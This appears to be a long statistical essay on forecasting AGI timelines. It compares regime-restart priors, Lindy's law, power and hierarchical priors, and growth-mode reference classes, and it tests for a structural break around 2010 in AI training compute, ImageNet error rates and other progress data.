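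The details of B's history matter less. If research before 2012 had the same chance under B as under A, instead of none, the 10.2% becomes 9.7%. If the forecaster divides B's initial 10% equally among regimes beginning in 2012, 2017 and 2020, the 10.2% becomes 11.0%.

### Defending the factor of 20

The ratio of 20 is an assumption that anyone relying on it has to defend. Because no probability can exceed 100%, evidence can be 20 times more likely under B only if it had at most a 5% chance under A. But A concerns only the annual chance of AGI, so programs could still get better at translation or chess under A, and a field could produce impressive tools for a century without reaching its main goal. If progress like that since 2012 had a 20% chance under A, the ratio is at most 5 and the forecast at most 6.5%. Earlier AI booms, which a later section examines, are the obvious evidence on how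 often AI makes impressive progress without reaching AGI.

A forecaster can make this objection precise by adding a hypothesis C, under which deep learning began a new regime for useful software but left the chance of AGI as it is under A. Suppose the initial probabilities are 80% for A and 10% each for B and C, and the evidence of progress is 20 times likelier under B or C than under A. The probability of B then rises only to 41%, and the forecast is 7.1% instead of 10.2%. More examples of useful software don't help to distinguish B from C. The forecaster needs evidence that would be surprising if AGI were still as far off as before, such as a single system learning many unrelated kinds of work without separate development for each.

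Combining several pieces of evidence can also inflate the ratio. Three test results that are each 2.7 times more likely under B give a combined ratio of about 20, but only if they are independent once we know which hypothesis is true. Results in mathematics, programming and translation may all have improved because a company trained one larger model. In that case, the second and third results add little evidence to the first.

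The initial 10% also has to exclude the progress that the ratio will count. One way to set it is from how often such large changes occur. If there is one per century on average, the chance of at least one during any given 14 years is about 13%. The chance of one in 2012 specifically is 1%, and the table shows how much lower the forecast is with that starting value. A forecaster who chose 2012 after seeing AlexNet's success should therefore use the chance of a change in any of the years they would have been willing to name. B's first-trial probability of 1/50 has to exclude the same progress. If recent progress is the reason for choosing 1/50 over 1/300, it has already raised the forecast, and including it in the ratio would count it twice.

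A forecaster who accepts the factor of 20 should also say what evidence would reverse it. Ten more years without AGI would lower B's probability only from 68% to 65%. A long stall in AI progress would be much stronger evidence against B, if a stall is unlikely under B.

### Regimes also end

The 13.7% under B assumes the regime lasts through 2036. But a forecaster who thinks one regime ended around 2012 has no reason to rule out another change in the next ten years. In *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006) account for this by using the size and timing of past breaks to estimate how likely new ones are and how large they may be. In their tests on US Treasury bill rates, this method forecast better than methods that ignore breaks, particularly at long horizons. *A Comparison of Forecasting Procedures For Macroeconomic Series*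 lists the probability of a future break among the main differences between the methods it tests.

AI has few past regimes to learn from. After the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, Astral Codex Ten's list of landmarks has four more in 57 years, or about one every 14 years. If the hazard is constant at 1/14 per year, there is a 52% chance of another landmark within ten years. But the gaps were 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, so the hazard does not look constant, and recent landmarks may seem more important now than they will in 50 years.

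### Lindy's law

Without data on earlier regimes, a forecaster can fall back on Lindy's law. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post from May 2026, illustrates the law with a visitor who reads on a sign when a geyser last erupted. If it was ten minutes ago, an eruption in the next hour is quite likely. If it was 100,000 years ago, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for the visitor to have arrived just before the next eruption.

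The formula follows from assuming that we observe a trend at a random point in its life, so that the share already past is equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. A trend that is t years old will end within s more years only if that share is above t/(t + s). The chance of this is

s / (t + s)

The chance is one half when s equals t, so the median time remaining equals the age. The earlier estimates of 16 years to another advance like deep learning and nine to another like the transformer come from this rule. The post on sigmoids applies it to improvement from scaling, a trend it dates from 2019. The trend was seven years old in 2026, so the chance that it would end within two years was 2/(7 + 2), or 22%.

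The result depends heavily on the starting year:

| Trend dated from | Median years left in 2026 | Ends within two years | Ends within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 16 | 11% | 38% |
| 2012 | 14 | 12.5% | 42% |
| 2017 | 9 | 18% | 53% |
| 2019 | 7 | 22% | 59% |
| 2024 | 2 | 50% | 83% |

People who date the regime from a recent breakthrough should therefore expect it to end sooner. Under this rule, someone who dates it from 2024 because of reasoning models must accept an even chance that it will end by 2028.

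Forecasters can also apply the rule to the absence of AGI, which had lasted 70 years. That gives a 10/80, or 12.5%, chance of AGI within ten years, the same ceiling as a count of calendar years from 1956. Lindy's law provides no basis for choosing between the durations of deep learning, scaling and the absence of AGI, and each choice leads to a different forecast for the next decade.

Lindy's law is Laplace's rule applied to the life of a trend, so Davidson's objection to the rule's high starting probability applies here too. Lindy's law gives a one-year-old project the same chance of finishing within a year as a 30-year-old project has of finishing within 30 years, so it is least suitable for the youngest regimes. Using half a virtual success instead of one lowers the 22% to 12%.

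The assumption that people ask the question at a random moment is also doubtful. A tourist may pass a geyser at any point in its cycle, but people ask how long an AI boom will last when it is attracting the most attention. That may be late in the boom, or early, when a breakthrough is new.

Astral Codex Ten offers Lindy's law only as a default for people who don't understand the process, and admits not knowing what the underlying distribution means for AI. An engineer who knows the limits of an aircraft engine can predict where speed records will stop without knowing how old the trend is. Similarly, spending plans and chip production are better evidence of how long scaling will continue than the number of years since 2019.

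Astral Codex Ten treats the rule as an upper limit on the wait for the next paradigm. Good ideas may get harder to find, but fields also gain researchers, and AI has gained them unusually fast. A new method could also spread quickly, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and companies now have the computers.

The possibility that a regime will end can raise or lower the forecast, depending on what follows. Suppose B's regime is still going at the end of 2026 and its remaining life follows Lindy's law, counted from 2012. If research has no chance of producing AGI once the regime ends, B's ten-year forecast falls from 13.7% to 10.2%. If an equally promising regime follows at once, with a fresh first-trial probability of 1/50, B's forecast rises to 14.7%. With 68% on B and the rest on A, the overall forecast is 7.8% in the first case and 10.9%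 in the second, compared with 10.2% if the regime can't end.

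## How far failures under earlier methods should count

Hypothesis A counts every failure to build AGI since 1956, and hypothesis B ignores the 56 that came before 2012. A forecaster can also count the old failures but give them less weight than recent ones. Statisticians call this partial pooling. They use it, for example, when an earlier drug trial is similar enough to a new one to be informative, but too different for the data to be merged.

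*Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models* (Ibrahim and Chen, 2000) gives a simple way to discount earlier failures. Its power prior raises the likelihood of the old data to a power w between 0 and 1. If p is the chance of AGI in any one year, the chance of 56 failures in a row is (1 − p)^56. Raising that to the power w gives (1 − p)^(56w), the chance of 56w failures, so each old failure counts as a fraction w of a new one. The forecast restarts fully when w is 0 and does not restart when w is 1.

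For a regime that began in 2012 with a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 is

10 / (N + 14 + 56w + 9)

| First-trial probability | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 13.7% | 11.5% | 9.9% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.1% | 7.3% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.1% | 3.0% | 2.8% | 2.6% |

At 1/50, giving the old failures half weight moves the forecast almost two thirds of the way from its value with a full restart to its value with no restart. At 1/300, the choice of the weight w hardly matters, for the same reason that the starting year hardly matters.

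Giving the old failures half weight produces the same forecast as counting 28 of them in full, which is what a start in 1984 would do. A weight of 0.25 matches a start in 1998. With most kinds of data, discounting the whole record would differ from dropping part of it. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (Reznik, 2026) proves that in large samples discounting a whole old record predicts better than keeping part of it at full weight, partly because the discarded measurements would have sharpened the estimate. But all 56 observations here are "no AGI", so dropping some of them loses no information that discounting would keep.

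Giving the earlier failures half weight is also equivalent to restarting fully in 2012 with a first-trial probability of 1/78 instead of 1/50. A forecaster who has already lowered the first-trial probability because of the earlier decades should therefore set the weight w to 0 to avoid counting those decades twice.

### Choosing the weight

The weight is easiest to choose when the forecaster knows how much the chance of success has changed. If deep learning tripled the yearly chance, as in an earlier example, w is about 1/3 and the forecast at 1/50 is 10.9%. More often, the forecaster doubts whether the old failures are relevant at all. *From priors to performance* (2026), an overview of methods for using old data, describes a mixture that suits this doubt. The mixture combines a prior built from the old data with one that ignores them, and updates their weights as new data arrive. If counting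 all the old failures and counting none start with equal weight, the forecast at 1/50 is 10.5%.

The power prior can't represent the view that failures under earlier methods make success under a new one more likely, because that would require a weight below zero. The lost keys example has this structure, since finding the kitchen empty made the garage more likely.

Ibrahim and Chen also allow a separate weight for each old dataset. A forecaster might count each of the 40 years to 1996 at 0.1, because computers were weak then, and each of the next 16 at 0.5. That adds up to 12 failures and gives 11.8%.

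They recommend trying several weights because the choice can change the result. In one example, they analysed a trial of the drug AZT in 183 patients, using an earlier trial of 823 patients as the old data. The range of plausible treatment effects included zero under four of their five settings. It excluded zero only under the setting that relied most on the earlier trial, with an average weight of 0.53.

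Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, derive the weight from how much studies differ. In the simplest case, with one old study, it is

w = 1 / (1 + 2mτ²/σ²)

where m is the number of old observations, σ² is the variance of single observations within the old study, and τ² is the variance of the true averages across studies. If the averages never differ, τ is zero and old data count in full. If τ is a tenth of σ, 100 old observations get a weight of 1/3 and are worth 33 new ones. A million would still be worth fewer than 50. Past a certain point, then, a longer record under old methods adds almost nothing, and what matters is how much one regime resembles another.

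Reznik's formula for the best weight has the same form, and it shows that such results fit the AGI record badly. If the yearly chance rose from 1/300 to 1/50 in 2012, the formula gives a weight of 0.45. This is surprisingly high for a sixfold change, because both chances nearly always produce a year without AGI, so the two regimes look alike in the data. As the old chance approaches zero, the weight falls only to 0.31, even though failures that were certain to happen carry no information. The fit is bad because the formula assumes that the data outweigh the forecaster's starting estimate, and 14 failures don't outweigh an estimate of 1/50.

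The forecaster can't rely on the data to set w either. Suppose every value between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at the start of 2012, and the first-trial probability is 1/50. The 14 failures since then raise the average value of w only from 0.50 to 0.51. Even with much richer data, methods for learning the weight are imperfect. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, 2023) proves that, for a common class of models, the learned weight shrinks to zero as data accumulate if the old and new data differ at all, and doesn't settle at one even if they agree completely. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) gives an example in which the method doesn't fully pool two almost identical studies.

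### Counting paradigms instead of years

The power prior treats each old year as separate evidence. But the ability to reach AGI may be a property of a whole paradigm, meaning a general approach to building AI. If so, 56 years spent on two incapable paradigms provide only two observations about how often paradigms are capable.

A hierarchical prior is suited to this. It treats each regime's chance of success as a draw from a shared distribution, and uses earlier regimes to learn about that distribution. Suppose an unknown proportion of paradigms are capable, every proportion from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the outset, and a capable paradigm has a first-trial probability of 1/20. Two paradigms have failed for good, and deep learning is the third. The forecast takes four steps:

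1. Averaged over all the proportions, the chance that two paradigms in a row are incapable is 1/3, and the chance that three are is 1/4. Given two failures, the third is therefore incapable with probability (1/4)/(1/3) = 3/4, and capable with probability 1/4. This is Laplace's rule applied to paradigms.
2. A capable paradigm would go 14 years without AGI with probability 19/33, or 58%. An incapable one certainly would. The probability that deep learning is capable therefore falls from 25% to (0.25 × 0.58)/(0.25 × 0.58 + 0.75) = 16%.
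3. If deep learning is capable, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/(20 + 14 + 9) = 23%.
4. Multiplying 16% by 23% gives a forecast of 3.7%, not counting AGI by other methods.

Ignoring the two earlier paradigms gives a forecast of 8.5%, about the same as in the earlier calculation that gave deep learning a 50% chance of being adequate. Counting their failures cuts the forecast by more than half, even though the model doesn't include how many years they took.

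| Earlier paradigms that failed | Chance deep learning is capable, in 2012 | The same, at the end of 2026 | AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 37% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 33% | 22% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 25% | 16% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 20% | 13% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 9% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 8% | 5% | 1.2% |

The table applies only if the earlier paradigms were definitely incapable of producing AGI. Perhaps one of them could have worked and researchers gave up too soon. If the forecaster knows only that two paradigms each went 28 years without AGI, the chance that deep learning is capable starts at 37% instead of 25%, and the ten-year forecast is 5.8%.

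Davidson's objection to Laplace's rule also applies to the uniform prior over proportions, because it gives the first paradigm a 50% chance of being capable. If a forecaster adds eight more imaginary failures to start at 10% instead, real failures change the forecast less. Two failed paradigms then lower the ten-year forecast only from 1.4% to 1.2%.

Evidence about deep learning itself can also make the earlier paradigms matter less. If a capable paradigm is 20 times more likely than an incapable one to produce the progress seen since 2012, the forecast is 18% when the two earlier failures are counted and 21% when they are not.

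### What counts as a paradigm

The arithmetic doesn't determine how many paradigms came before deep learning. Treating everything before 2012 as one approach gives a forecast of 5.2%. Separating early programs that reasoned with symbols, later ones that stored specialists' knowledge as rules, and small neural networks gives 2.9%. If all neural networks since the 1950s are a single paradigm, with one failed rival and 70 years of its own failures, the forecast for it is about 1%.

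Each further division of recent history restarts the forecast. Ordinarily, a restart only removes failed years, but in the hierarchical model it also adds a failed paradigm, because the usual reason for restarting is that the previous approach could not have produced AGI.

| Current paradigm began | Earlier paradigms that failed | Ordinary restart at 1/20 | Hierarchical forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
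| 2012 | 2 | 23% | 3.7% |
| 2017 | 3 | 26% | 3.8% |
| 2020 | 4 | 29% | 3.8% |
| 2024 | 5 | 32% | 4.2% |

The two effects almost cancel. This is the best answer so far to the worry that forecasters can keep restarting whenever something impressive happens. They can, but each time they have to count another promising approach as a failure. The cancellation isn't exact in general, and it depends on the forecaster counting deep learning before the transformer as a failure. Someone who thinks it was a step towards the transformer shouldn't count it as a failure, but then has no good reason to leave out the years spent on it either.

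Oddly, the model also gives an untried successor better odds than deep learning. If a fourth paradigm replaced deep learning on the first day of 2027, it would have a 23% chance of being capable, compared with 16% for deep learning, because the new paradigm would have no failures yet. Its ten-year forecast would be 8.0%, more than twice deep learning's. A forecaster who finds that absurd is probably relying on what deep learning has achieved, which this outside view leaves out.

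### How economists forecast after a break

Economists have tested similar methods on data where forecasts can soon be checked. In the study mentioned earlier, Pesaran and colleagues tested a method with a hierarchical prior on US Treasury bill rates. They fitted the model to monthly data from 1947 to 1997 and found six breaks, which divide the record into seven regimes. Within each regime, a simple equation predicts this month's rate from last month's. The model treats the parameters of each equation as draws from a shared distribution. It pools the regimes almost completely if they are alike and estimates each one almost separately if they differ widely.

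The method first estimates the probability that the current regime will last until the forecast date. The forecast uses the current regime's equation if that regime lasts, and a new equation drawn from the shared distribution if it ends. Forecasts for later dates rely more on the new equation, and therefore on what all seven regimes have in common.

They then forecast each month from January 1998 to December 2002:

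| Method | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical prior that allows new breaks | 1.36 |
| The most recent five years only | 2.00 |
| All data, with older months counting less | 2.04 |
| All data, counted equally | 2.06 |

Giving less weight to old months hardly helped by itself. The hierarchical method did better largely because it allowed for new breaks, and one seems to have happened around the end of 2000, when rates began to fall sharply. After that, forecasts that used only the last regime were too high. In 2001 and 2002, the actual rate was in the most extreme tenth of their predicted range two thirds of the time, but it was never in the most extreme tenth of the hierarchical method's range.

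This is encouraging but narrow evidence. All 60 forecasts start from the same month, so the test is little more than one episode in one series. Pesaran and colleagues also say the simpler approach should do well when the latest regime has produced plenty of data and is unlikely to end soon. The deep learning era has so far given us 14 yearly observations, and few people would bet that AI methods will stay the same for ten years.

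Using data from before a shift makes a forecast less noisy but biases it towards the old average. Pesaran and Timmermann prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a forecaster should use more of the old data when the shift was small, when the series became noisier after it, and when the new record is short.

In practice, the best share of old data to use was hard to estimate. In 5,000 simulated runs of each experiment, a method that estimated it usually did slightly worse than one that dropped all data from before the estimated break. The first method needed good estimates of the break's date and size, which it rarely had. For small breaks, a plain average of forecasts from many starting dates did particularly well. *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks* (Anatolyev and Kitov, 2007) gives each period between breaks its own weight and reports lower errors in simulations.

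### An event that has never happened

The case for using old data when the new record is short also applies to AGI, but the old data doesn't reduce noise in the same way. In an interest-rate series, high and low months partly cancel, so a longer record gives a steadier average. The old AGI data are all failures, so adding them can only lower the forecast probability of AGI. Whether that improves the forecast depends entirely on whether the old failures are relevant.

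A forecaster also can't choose the weight by checking which one would have predicted best in the past. With a starting probability of 1/50, counting all the old failures gave an 88% chance to the 14 years without AGI after 2012, while a full restart gave 78%, so full counting scores better on those years. (The earlier comparison of starting years favoured 2012 because it also scored the 1956 count on the failures before 2012.) But a forecast that AGI was impossible would score better still, and the ranking would be the same whether AGI were one year away or a thousand.

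The idea of using past regimes to estimate how much regimes differ does transfer to AGI forecasting. But Pesaran and colleagues had seven regimes, each with many months of varied data. AI has perhaps two or three earlier paradigms, and the only outcome the forecaster has for each is that it didn't produce AGI.

### Growth modes as a reference class

Another way to find more regimes is to look outside AI. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) models two million years of world economic output as a series of growth modes. In each mode, output doubles at a steady rate until a much faster mode takes over. He compares these modes with an earlier one, the growth of animal brains.

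| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | | 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times | more than 9.2 by 2000 |

In this model, the industrial doubling time is shorter than the roughly 15 years observed recently because the world is still moving into the industrial mode. Hanson assumes the next change is drawn from the same distributions as the earlier ones. If the next speed-up matches one of the three earlier ones, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson mentions computers that replace most human labour as one possible cause, in which case AGI would start a new mode.

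This is roughly a hierarchical forecast, and three speed-ups are very few to base it on. If the next speed-up is drawn from the same distribution, it is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth among the four. It therefore has an even chance of falling outside the range of the other three, so the narrow estimate of one to two weeks is much less certain than it looks.

The timing is even less certain. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings as farming or hunting, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for as many doublings as the brain mode, the date is 2072. Another way of counting the doublings gives 2067, 2075 and 2120. When Hanson refitted the model to data that stopped in 1900, the estimated date of the shift to industry moved from 2020 to about 2060, though the estimated industrial doubling time barely changed. In the abstract of a later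 version, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

Hanson's standard for a new regime is far stricter than the ones people apply to AI. In a later essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson argues that most big changes belong to an existing growth mode, and that only a few so far have started a faster one. By that standard, deep learning would be a new regime only if it greatly accelerated the whole economy. Better scores in translation or image recognition would count as ordinary progress within the industrial mode.

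Economic history may not contain separate regimes. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits output since 10,000 BCE with one continuously accelerating process plus random shocks. On a suitable scale, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from a straight line. Taken literally, the model implies that output will become infinite, with a median date of 2047. Roodman doesn't expect that, but he takes the result as a sign that growth is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. A forecaster who prefers this model has no past regime changes to count.

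The data can't easily settle the matter. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* finds most pre-modern growth figures extremely unreliable, and traces one widely used set, covering 10,000 to 400 BCE, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. It concludes that a one-off acceleration in modern times fits the evidence at least as well as a long-running acceleration. If the acceleration was a one-off, the reference class for regime changes would have only one member.

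## The evidence for a break in AI progress around 2010

Data on AI systems' training compute, their test results, and the work that went into them can show whether anything changed around 2010, while the absence of AGI can't. If deep learning began a new regime, some of these series may contain a structural break, a lasting change in the level or slope of a trend.

### How to test for a break

The simplest test applies when someone has named the date in advance. The economist Gregory Chow proposed it in 1960. The tester fits one straight line to the whole series, then fits separate lines to the data before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether they fit better by more than luck would explain:

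F = [(S₁ − S₂) / k] / [S₂ / (n − m)]

S₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₂ is the sum around the two lines, and n is the number of observations. The number of coefficients that can change at the break is k, which is two if both the level and the slope can change. The two lines together have m coefficients, in this case four. If a quantity grows by a steady percentage, the tester uses its logarithm, which follows a straight line.

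Chow's test can indicate a break where none exists if the tester picks the date because the series looks bent there, as Ball, Schimmelpfennig and Wang warn in *Is U.S. Agricultural Productivity Growth Slowing?*. Random variation makes some dates look more like breaks than others, and someone who searches will find the most impressive one. With 20 independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Tests at neighbouring dates use mostly the same data, so the chance is lower in practice, but the test still needs a stricter threshold for significance.

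In 1993, Donald Andrews worked out how high the threshold must be when the date of the break is unknown. The tester calculates the statistic at every possible date, usually leaving out the first and last 15% of the record, and takes the largest value. The threshold is set so that this value would seldom exceed it if the series had no break. Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, extended the theory to several breaks. A tester can look for these one at a time, splitting the record at each break found.

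In *Structural Breaks* (2012), the econometrician Bruce Hansen tests US economic growth from 1960 to 2011 for a break by searching across possible dates. The largest test statistic was 27, just above the 26.7 needed for a 1% false alarm rate. A statistic of 18.5 would have been enough if the date had been chosen in advance. Because the searched test finds too many breaks in small samples, Hansen then simulated similar data without a break. The estimated chance of such a large statistic rose from 0.8% to 10.6%, so the evidence for a break was no longer significant.

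People chose 2010 and 2012 as break dates for AI after seeing what deep learning could do, so a claimed break at either date has to meet the stricter threshold for searched dates.

### Training compute

The best evidence for a break comes from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which covers 123 systems from 1952 to early 2022. Each system had to learn from data, have experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also needed some sign of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations, a major benchmark result or use in a notable product. Papers from 2020 onwards had not had time to collect citations, so the researchers chose among them subjectively.

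They left out a few systems with unusually low compute and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the rest:

| Systems included | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 months | 16 to 31 months |
| 1952–2011 | 26 | 19.6 months | 16 to 25 months |
| 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 months | 5.0 to 6.2 months |
| 2012–2022 | 91 | 5.7 months | 4.9 to 6.7 months |
| Large-scale systems, late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17 months |

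The intervals come from refitting the lines to 1,000 random resamples of the data. Each time, the researchers also multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between one half and two, because they think most of the estimates are accurate to within a factor of two.

The doubling-time intervals before and after 2010 are far apart. Starting the deep learning era in 2012 instead of 2010 moves seven systems into the earlier period, which shortens its doubling time by less than two months and barely changes the later one. Among systems that set a new compute record, the doubling time also fell, from 19.9 months before 2009 to 7.2 months between 2009 and 2016, although these figures are based on only ten and seven systems, respectively.

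The researchers didn't run a formal test for a break, but their intervals can be used for a rough one. Compute doubled 0.56 times a year before 2010 and 2.14 times a year afterwards. The difference is about ten times its standard error, and squaring that ratio gives a test statistic of roughly 110. Hansen's 1% threshold is 12.2 for a change in one coefficient at a date chosen by searching the data. That threshold assumes a somewhat different kind of data, and the systems are not a random sample, but the statistic is about nine times as large as the threshold.

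There is an even simpler reason to believe growth sped up at some point. The fitted line for the later period begins at about 10¹⁵ operations in 2010. Extended back to 1990, the line gives a training compute of about 125 operations, too few to train even a toy network. No plausible error in the old data is large enough to make the later growth rate fit the whole record.

The date and sharpness of the change are much less certain. With nineteen systems in 58 years, about one every three years, the data are too sparse to distinguish a sudden acceleration in 2010 from a gradual one over the previous decade. The researchers saw no jump in compute at the transition. In a 2024 update, Epoch AI raised the possibility that growth has been accelerating smoothly, in which case the series has no natural starting year.

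The selection of systems could also affect the slopes. The dataset favours academic papers in English over commercial systems, which often don't disclose their compute. It counts compute only for the final training run, not for the experiments that led up to it. The 19 early systems are ones that people still considered important decades later, and minor systems from that period are harder to find than minor recent ones. These biases might change the doubling times somewhat, but probably not by a factor of four.

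Before 2010, training compute grew at roughly the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This suggests that researchers mostly kept their spending steady and got more compute because chips improved. Since 2010, according to Epoch AI, most of the growth has come from higher spending. The fitted line rose about 60-million-fold between 2010 and 2022, compared with the roughly 100-fold growth expected at the old pace. The break in compute therefore largely reflects a greater willingness to spend on training a single system.

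The number of parameters, the other common measure of a system's size, is also a measure of inputs, but its growth shows no obvious change around 2010. *Compute Trends* cites an earlier analysis, partly by the same researchers, which found that parameter counts doubled every 18 to 24 months from 2000 to 2021 in every area of application except language models, where they began doubling every four to eight months at some point between 2016 and 2018.

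### Earlier and later estimates

Training compute grew much faster after 2012, according to the first well-known estimate. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated a 300,000-fold increase between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. That is about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.4 months, but *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* notes that the estimate used only about 15 systems.

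Over nearly the same years, the larger dataset gives a similar doubling time of 3.7 months. The disagreement therefore comes from what happened next and how to interpret it. A single line through all the systems is steeper than the main trend because it includes the very large ones that companies trained from late 2015, starting with AlphaGo. The larger study treats these very large systems separately, but only tentatively. Its researchers first picked them out by eye, then chose a statistical cutoff that matched their selection. With other cutoffs, the large systems' doubling time ranged from 10 to 12 months.

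OpenAI's estimate of faster growth is consistent with a break. In 2019 OpenAI added ten older papers to its analysis and found that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012, so growth in its data speeds up at about the same time.

The size of the increase is less reliable. Epoch AI's later database lists 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations for AlexNet and 6.5 × 10²⁰ for AlphaGo Zero, an increase of about 1,400-fold, which is roughly 1/200 of OpenAI's figure. A growth rate that depends on a few extreme systems can change a lot when the estimate for one of them is revised, while a line fitted through 98 systems is much less sensitive to such revisions.

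The faster pace has also lasted. Using 428 notable systems since 2010, Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.7-fold a year (90% interval 4.3 to 5.2), or doubled every 5.4 months, which is close to the earlier estimate of 5.6. Because these data begin in 2010, they can't show whether growth was slower before then.

They can also show whether the growth rate of compute changed again at the other proposed starting years. In the 2024 update, Epoch AI compared steady exponential growth with three alternatives: a sudden change in growth rate, a jump in level, and continuous acceleration. It scored them with a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra coefficients. For notable systems in general, no alternative reliably scored better than steady growth.

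There was strong evidence that growth slowed among systems that ranked in the ten largest when they came out. It fell to about 4.2-fold a year around 2018. Epoch AI suggests that deep learning experiments had been small compared with the computers already available, so developers could expand quickly until they needed large, specially built clusters. It isn't confident in this explanation, and the size and date of the slowdown depend on which systems it includes.

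Compute for language models grew faster than for other systems after the transformer, at 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024. But growth for the largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, when they had caught up with the largest systems of other kinds. Epoch AI's data include too few language models from before 2017 to show whether their growth changed that year. The compute record gives some support to a starting year around 2010 to 2012, and almost no support to 2017 or 2020.

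### Image recognition

Compute is an input, and a new regime in AI should also change what systems can do. AlexNet's win in 2012 is the most famous example. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measured how many years of progress at the previous rate the win represented.

The best entry in the ImageNet contest mislabeled 28.2% of images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet mislabeled 16.4%. How far ahead of the trend that was depends on how one measures progress:

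| Measure of progress | Gain from 2010 to 2011 | Gain from 2011 to 2012 | AlexNet's lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3 years |
| Halvings of the error rate | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 years |
| Rise in 1 ÷ error rate | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6 years |

On the first measure, AlexNet made about four years of progress in one, which put it three years ahead. AI Impacts considers the other two measures more realistic, because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. None of the three leads reaches AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a large discontinuity.

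These results are weak evidence in either direction. The contest had run only twice before AlexNet entered, so the earlier trend is just the difference between two error rates. A slightly lower error rate in 2011 would have made AlexNet's lead much smaller. At 23.8%, for example, the lead on the first measure would have been less than one year instead of three.

The study also measured a jump in the level of performance, whereas a new regime could mainly change the rate of progress. Later results suggest that progress did speed up. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives error rates of 15.3% for a variant of AlexNet in 2012 and 4.5% for the best system in 2015. That is a fall of about a third each year, compared with 9% between 2010 and 2011. Progress slowed again after 2015, at least until 2020.

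According to the same page, image recognition programs took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and then only three more to pass a trained one. This doesn't necessarily mean that progress accelerated. A program improving at a constant pace could easily show the same pattern, because the two periods cover different amounts of improvement. The untrained level was the median score of five people, who got 81% of the images right, and the trained level was one person's error rate of 5.1%.

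### Speech, translation and games

A general break in AI performance should show up in many fields at about the same time. The Entropic Thoughts blog post *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* charts accuracy at finding objects in images, which hardly improved for years and then began to rise in 2012 or 2013. Its charts of speech recognition and image recognition also turn upward. These charts fit the view that deep learning caused a break, but the post doesn't test for one, and its author chose the charts to illustrate a revolution.

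Speech recognition is the best candidate for a break before AlexNet, since the leading laboratories had already adopted deep networks by then. Deep learning arrived later in other fields. Epoch AI's database dates the first version of AlphaGo to October 2015, Google's large neural translation system to September 2016, and AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess as well as Go, to December 2017. If deep learning caused breaks in the trends for translation scores and Go ratings, they should appear several years after 2010.

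Chess is the clearest case of progress without deep learning. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, twenty years before AlphaZero, using fast search and rules written by people. A change in the strength of chess programs around 2010 would therefore need some other explanation. Katja Grace's 2013 survey of algorithmic progress in six areas, including chess and Go, can't settle whether there was a break, because it came out before deep learning had transformed either game and has almost no later data to compare with the old trends.

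Performance therefore gives some support for a series of separate breaks, beginning with speech and images, but not for a general break around 2010. This makes it harder to choose a starting year. A forecaster who starts the new regime when the first field changes would choose a date around 2010, while one who waits until deep learning has spread to most fields might choose 2016 or later. AGI has to do virtually every cognitive task, which is a reason to prefer the later date. But the earlier date is more suitable if the aim is to identify when a workable method became available.

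### Papers and attention

The number of papers is a rough measure of how much research people do. Davidson used 11% annual growth in AI papers, which is an average over two decades. The growth rate could have changed partway through that period, but the average gives no sign of a change as large as the one in compute.

The share of researchers using deep learning changed much faster. According to Entropic Thoughts, only one or two of the 2012 entries it plots used deep learning, and a year later nearly all did. A field can switch methods like this without growing any faster, because the same people move from one approach to another.

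The number of notable systems rises more gradually. Among those for which Epoch AI has compute estimates, five date from 2010, five from 2011, eight from 2012, ten from 2013 and 38 from 2019. This increase partly reflects the selection rules, since a paper can qualify by getting more than 1,000 citations, which is easier in a larger field.

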